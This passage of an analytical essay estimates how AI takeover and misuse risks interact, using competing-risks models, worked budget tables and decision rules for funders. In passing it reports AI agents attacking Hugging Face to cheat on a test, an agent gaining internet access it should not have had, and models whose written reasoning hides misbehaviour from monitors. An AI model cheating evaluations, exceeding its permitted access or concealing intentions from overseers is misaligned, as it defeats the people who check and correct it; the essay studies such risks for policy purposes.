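Small incidents may also have different causes from catastrophes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, which takes less planning and concealment than seizing lasting control from humans. Someone who asks a chatbot about chemical weapons needs only one useful answer, so such incidents are better evidence about carelessness than about whether AI would stay obedient during a coup. A forecaster who saw a pattern of joint incidents could reasonably raise the ratio for pandemics and leave the ratio for coups almost unchanged. This would change the estimate only slightly, since even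 raising the ratio from 2 to 3 for all misuse adds only two percentage points.

### Removing one cause

The most direct evidence would come from preventing misuse in randomly chosen worlds and counting takeovers. If prevention changed nothing else, the proportion of those worlds with a takeover would estimate the net risk without a copula or an assumption about $\rho$. A few hundred worlds would be enough to distinguish a net risk of 30% from the 24% that independence implies, compared with thousands for the four-group method.

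Economists study partial versions of this experiment. Authorities sometimes cut an unemployed person's benefits as a sanction, which may push that person into a job or out of the labour force. *Identification of the Timing-of-Events Model with Multiple Competing Exit Risks* describes a model that separates these two effects, even when unrecorded characteristics influence both exits and how soon the sanction arrives. Comparing people before and after a sanction is valid only if they didn't change their behaviour in anticipation of it. That condition is hard to meet for AI regulation, because developers and governments usually expect it and often help to write it.

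Developers could run such experiments on a small scale. When a company blocks a session because the user is trying to misuse an agent, nobody learns whether the agent would later have misbehaved on its own. In simulated sessions, the company could turn the block off at random and watch what happens. This would show whether the situations that attract misuse are also the ones in which agents misbehave on their own, though only for minor failures.

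Changes to real systems are harder to interpret. In response to its incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. If reported misbehaviour falls, any of these changes could be responsible, or the newer models could behave better. Reported misbehaviour could also rise because the monitoring finds more of it. Watt and Rigby faced the same difficulty when they argued over whether vaccination had made measles deadlier. If governments prevented all misuse worldwide, the result would be only one observation.

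### Warning signs and withdrawal from service

Maintenance engineers have a method for cases where one cause is a response to signs of the other, as when a crew replaces a component that seems about to fail. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed the model behind it, called random signs censoring, which Lindqvist describes. It assumes that a component gives some signal before it fails, and that the crew's chance of noticing doesn't depend on the component's age at failure. The failures that the crew misses are then a fair sample of all the failures that would have happened:

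$$G_1(t) = P(T_1 \le t \mid T_1 < T_2) = \frac{F_1(t)}{F_1(\infty)}.$$

Suppose a developer runs 100 AI agents and withdraws any that show warning signs. It withdraws 60, including 20 in the first month. The other 40 eventually do something harmful, 10 of them in the first month. A quarter of the observed failures came in the first month, so without withdrawals a quarter of all 100 agents would have failed by then. A calculation that assumes withdrawal and failure times are independent would give only 11%.

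This model assumes that every withdrawn agent would eventually have failed, and that these unseen failure times follow the same pattern as the observed ones. Since each agent is withdrawn before it would have failed, withdrawals must come earlier, on the whole, than observed failures. Records with the opposite pattern would refute the model. In the example, withdrawals did come earlier, with a third of them but only a quarter of the failures happening in the first month. If some withdrawals were false alarms, meaning the agents would never have failed, the estimate would be too high.

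The model suits the question of how dangerous AI systems would be if nobody withdrew the ones that looked suspicious. It doesn't suit takeover and misuse, because a misuse catastrophe isn't a response to warnings of takeover. Even when the model is applied to withdrawals, its central assumption is doubtful. Fortune reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before. If the systems that would fail later are also better at hiding their intentions, monitors will miss more of them, and late failures will be overrepresented among observed failures. The formula would then underestimate how many systems would fail early.

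The published cases also include only failures. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it shouldn't have had, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI quarantined the internal model only after the break-in. The random signs model also needs cases in which someone acts on the warning and the failure never happens, so developers would have to publish those withdrawals along with their failures.

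## Using the estimates to decide which risk to reduce

Governments and funders will probably have to choose between measures against misuse and measures against takeover before anyone finds evidence that narrows the range much. Misuse has a crude risk of 21%, so it is tempting to say that preventing it would avert a 21% chance of catastrophe. This is usually too high, because takeover would follow in some of the worlds that the measure saves. The real benefit is the total risk minus the net risk of takeover:

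$$F_1(\tau) + F_2(\tau) - G_1(\tau) = F_2(\tau) - P(T_2 < T_1 \le \tau).$$

In other words, prevention helps only in the worlds where misuse comes first and takeover would not have followed by the date. The total risk in the running example is 42%. All four models described earlier fit that forecast, but they imply very different benefits:

| Model | Risk left after preventing misuse | Benefit in percentage points |
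|---|---|---|
| Takeover never follows | 21% | 21 |
| Independence | 24% | 18 |
| Half of worlds fragile | 30% | 12 |
| Each catastrophe close behind the other | 42% | 0 |

Prevention can be useful even when its estimated benefit is zero. In the last model, if the forecast covers ten years and someone prevents a misuse catastrophe in year two, takeover comes in year six. People gain four years, which they could use to make takeover less likely.

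The table also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If a misuse catastrophe is a fraction $w$ as bad as a takeover, and preventing misuse would lead to takeover in $k$ of the 21 misuse-first worlds, the benefit of preventing misuse is $21w - k$. With the fragile-worlds figure of $k = 9$, this is negative when $w$ is below 43%. The people who argued about whether coups might avert takeovers disagreed about both $w$ and $k$.

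### Why the separate benefits do not add up

In the fragile-worlds model, preventing misuse alone lowers the total risk by 12 points, and so does preventing takeover alone. Preventing both lowers it by 42 points, which is 18 more than the two separate benefits combined. Those 18 points come from worlds where both catastrophes would happen by the date, so preventing only one still leaves the other. In general, the separate benefits add up to the total risk minus $P(T_1 \le \tau,\ T_2 \le \tau)$. Under independence they add up to 36 of the 42 points, and they reach 42 only if no world would suffer both catastrophes.

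Each measure is therefore worth more if the other is also in place. In the fragile-worlds model, preventing takeover gains 12 points if misuse remains possible, but 30 points if misuse is also prevented. Neither figure is the true contribution of takeover to the total.

The separate benefits of removing each of two risks can also add up to more than the benefit of removing both. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of five people who died after exposure to several risk factors. Removing either hepatitis C or smoking would have prevented 60% of the deaths, and removing both would have prevented 80%. At least two of the five deaths needed both factors, so they are counted in both 60% figures. The same could happen with a coup that needs both a stolen AI model and a corrupt general, since removing either would prevent it. For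 takeover and misuse, the separate benefits usually add up to less than the total, because each can end the process without the other.

Economists have another reason not to add up the benefits of reducing each risk. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters that reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly. In one example, two disasters are certain to happen and each would halve consumption. Society would sacrifice up to 40% of its consumption to avert one of them but only up to 60% to avert both, because each further sacrifice hurts more. If averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption, society does best by averting only one.

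In that example, a second disaster raises the amount society would pay to avert the first from 33% to 40%, because a poorer society values its remaining consumption more. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) likewise finds that the risk of an economic collapse makes averting pandemics more worthwhile, and vice versa. With irreversible catastrophes, a second risk has the opposite effect. The risk of takeover makes preventing misuse less valuable, since a takeover may destroy whatever prevention saved.

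### A budget choice that depends on dependence

Suppose a funder has $200 million, enough for either of two programmes. A misuse safeguard would prevent every misuse catastrophe, while an alignment programme would prevent 10 out of every 21 takeovers. Neither would change anything else. Suppose also that misuse catastrophes can happen only in the first half of the period, perhaps because society develops better defences by the second half, and that takeover is possible only in the second half.

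A world saved from takeover is then in no further danger from misuse, so the alignment programme lowers the total risk by 10 points whatever the dependence. The safeguard's benefit depends on the hazard ratio $\rho$. Of the 79 worlds that get through the first half without help, 58 also escape takeover. The 21 worlds that the safeguard saves face $\rho$ times the usual hazard, so the number of them that escape takeover is

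$$21 \times \left(\frac{58}{79}\right)^{\rho}.$$

The next table gives the total risk remaining under each programme. The last column shows what $400 million could buy if the alignment programme also prevents 10 of every 21 takeovers in the worlds that the safeguard saves.

| $\rho$ | Safeguard only | Alignment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 24% | 32% | 13% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 14% |
| 2 | 31% | 32% | 16% |
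| 3 | 34% | 32% | 18% |
| 5 | 38% | 32% | 20% |

The safeguard is the better choice if $\rho$ is below about 2.4, and alignment is better if $\rho$ is higher. That threshold is well inside the range of ½ to 5 that seemed reasonable earlier, so either could be the better choice. A funder who used crude risks would choose the safeguard at every ratio, because they would think it averts 21 points of risk and alignment only 10.

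The reversal depends on the timing of the two catastrophes. If both were equally likely throughout the period, and each would follow the other equally often, stronger dependence would shrink both benefits in the same proportion, so the safeguard would stay about twice as good as alignment. To choose between the programmes, the funder needs to know both how often takeover would follow misuse and how often misuse would follow takeover.

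### When the funder can ignore dependence

Now suppose the safeguard is weaker and prevents only 9 of the 21 misuse catastrophes. Its benefit is 9 points if takeover would never have followed and zero if it always would have. The alignment programme gains 10 points in either case, so the funder should choose it and doesn't need to estimate $\rho$.

The original safeguard's benefit could be anywhere from zero to 21 points, and neither programme is better across that whole range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) compares two rules for such cases. Maximin means choosing the option with the better worst case, which is alignment, because the safeguard might have no benefit. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smaller. Alignment could fall up to 11 points short and the safeguard up to 10, so the safeguard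 is narrowly better by this rule. Limiting $\rho$ to between ½ and 5 changes neither result.

A funder who is willing to put probabilities on $\rho$ can compare averages instead. If $\rho$ is ½, 2 or 5 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, the safeguard gains 11.3 points on average, slightly more than alignment. Maximin seems too cautious, since it would reject the safeguard even if a large $\rho$ were very unlikely.

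The funder might also split the money. *Coping with Inductive Risk* describes a 2009 result by Charles Manski for a planner who can give one treatment to some people and another to the rest. Under minimax regret, the planner should use a mixture, which in this example means spending 52% on the safeguard and 48% on alignment. Because the funder has only one world to treat, the result applies here only if half the money buys half the effect. If so, the split would be at most about 5 points worse than the best choice.

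### How people divide money between existential risks

People may make poor choices even when they know the probabilities. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that tries to prevent existential catastrophes. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million between projects against three independent risks, with the aim of minimising the chance that any of the three catastrophes would happen. They saw how likely each catastrophe was and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce its probability. Each participant did this for six of the 120 sets of risks that the researchers had generated.

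When risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

$$\prod_i (s_i + a_i v_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the chance of surviving risk $i$ with no spending on it, $v_i$ is the amount spent, and $a_i$ is the improvement per dollar. The best strategy gives priority to risks with a low ratio of $s_i$ to $a_i$, so the chance of survival matters as well as the improvement per dollar. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, whereas raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%.

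The 2,072 participants included in the analysis were good at favouring the risks that money could reduce most. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model to the choices and found a weight of 0.97 on survival chances, while the best allocations would have needed 3.63. The weight on the improvement that money could buy was much closer to the best value, at 2.39 compared with 2.98.

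The first experiment had 783 of these participants. In the second, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of survival instead of disaster, and 492 also saw how many times the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither change improved the allocations. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed a check question and were excluded, compared with about a third of people in the other groups.

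The participants were ordinary members of the public, and policymakers might do better. The problems were also set up so that the last dollar spent on reducing a risk achieved as much as the first, which is rarely true in practice. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, instead of asking them to compare measures one at a time. The funder's table above does this, and it can include dependence because each figure accounts for both catastrophes.

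When Elga shared the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo replied that multiplying the chances of survival makes little difference if every risk is at most about 10%. The benefits of separate measures then roughly add up, so one can fund whichever measure reduces its own risk most per dollar. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in such cases. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth 24% more. Elga added that the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020).

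### When the risks are dependent

Grilo's approximation relies on the risks being independent as well as small. If two independent risks are 1% each, the chance that both occur is only 1 in 10,000, so adding the benefits of removing each one introduces little error. But if the two 1% risks always occur together, removing only one of them has no benefit.

The product rule fails too. In the fragile-worlds model, the chance of escaping each catastrophe on its own is 70%. Multiplying these chances gives 49%, but 58% of worlds escape both. A measure's value depends on how dangerous the other risk is in the worlds it saves, and in this model those worlds are unusually prone to takeover.

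Ord also argues that larger risks matter disproportionately, and more so when risks are positively correlated. Suppose takeover has a net risk of 20% and misuse a net risk of 10%. If no world would suffer both, removing takeover lowers the total risk by 20 percentage points and removing misuse lowers it by 10. If the risks are independent, the reductions are 18 and 8 points. If every world that would suffer misuse would also suffer takeover, the reductions are 10 and zero.

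*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies the product rule to individuals. If AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and pandemics have a 10% chance, someone should work on pandemics only if they could reduce that risk by at least nine times as many percentage points as they could reduce AI risk. A commenter doubted that the uncertainties are independent, since the chance of recovering from a collapse affects many risks at once. The author replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics. That is plausible for natural pandemics but not for those engineered with AI, because their risk also depends on how capable AI becomes.

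### Signs of a misused estimate

A policy paper that recommends spending half of an AI safety budget on misuse because misuse accounts for half of the risk is treating a crude risk as the benefit of prevention. Ord suggests dividing resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total when nobody knows which risk is easier to reduce, but "contribution" can mean several things. The forecaster interviewed earlier thought that takeover would have followed misuse in 9 worlds and misuse would have followed takeover in 4. By those answers, preventing misuse would reduce the total risk by 12 points and preventing takeover would reduce it by 17, although the two crude risks are equal. Readers can check a paper by adding up the claimed benefits of removing each cause. If the sum equals the total risk, the paper has either used crude risks or assumed that no world would suffer both catastrophes.

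An unstated assumption of independence is harder to spot. A paper probably makes one if it gives a single net risk without a range, or multiplies the chances of surviving each catastrophe. In the funder's example, assuming independence makes the safeguard look 5 points better than alignment, so the funder would choose the safeguard because of an assumption no one had argued for.

The last sign is a figure for "takeover risk absent misuse" given without naming the intervention that prevents the misuse. In the earlier examples, tight control of model weights and a ban on open release both prevented all misuse, but the first lowered total risk from 42% to 20% and the second only to 37%.
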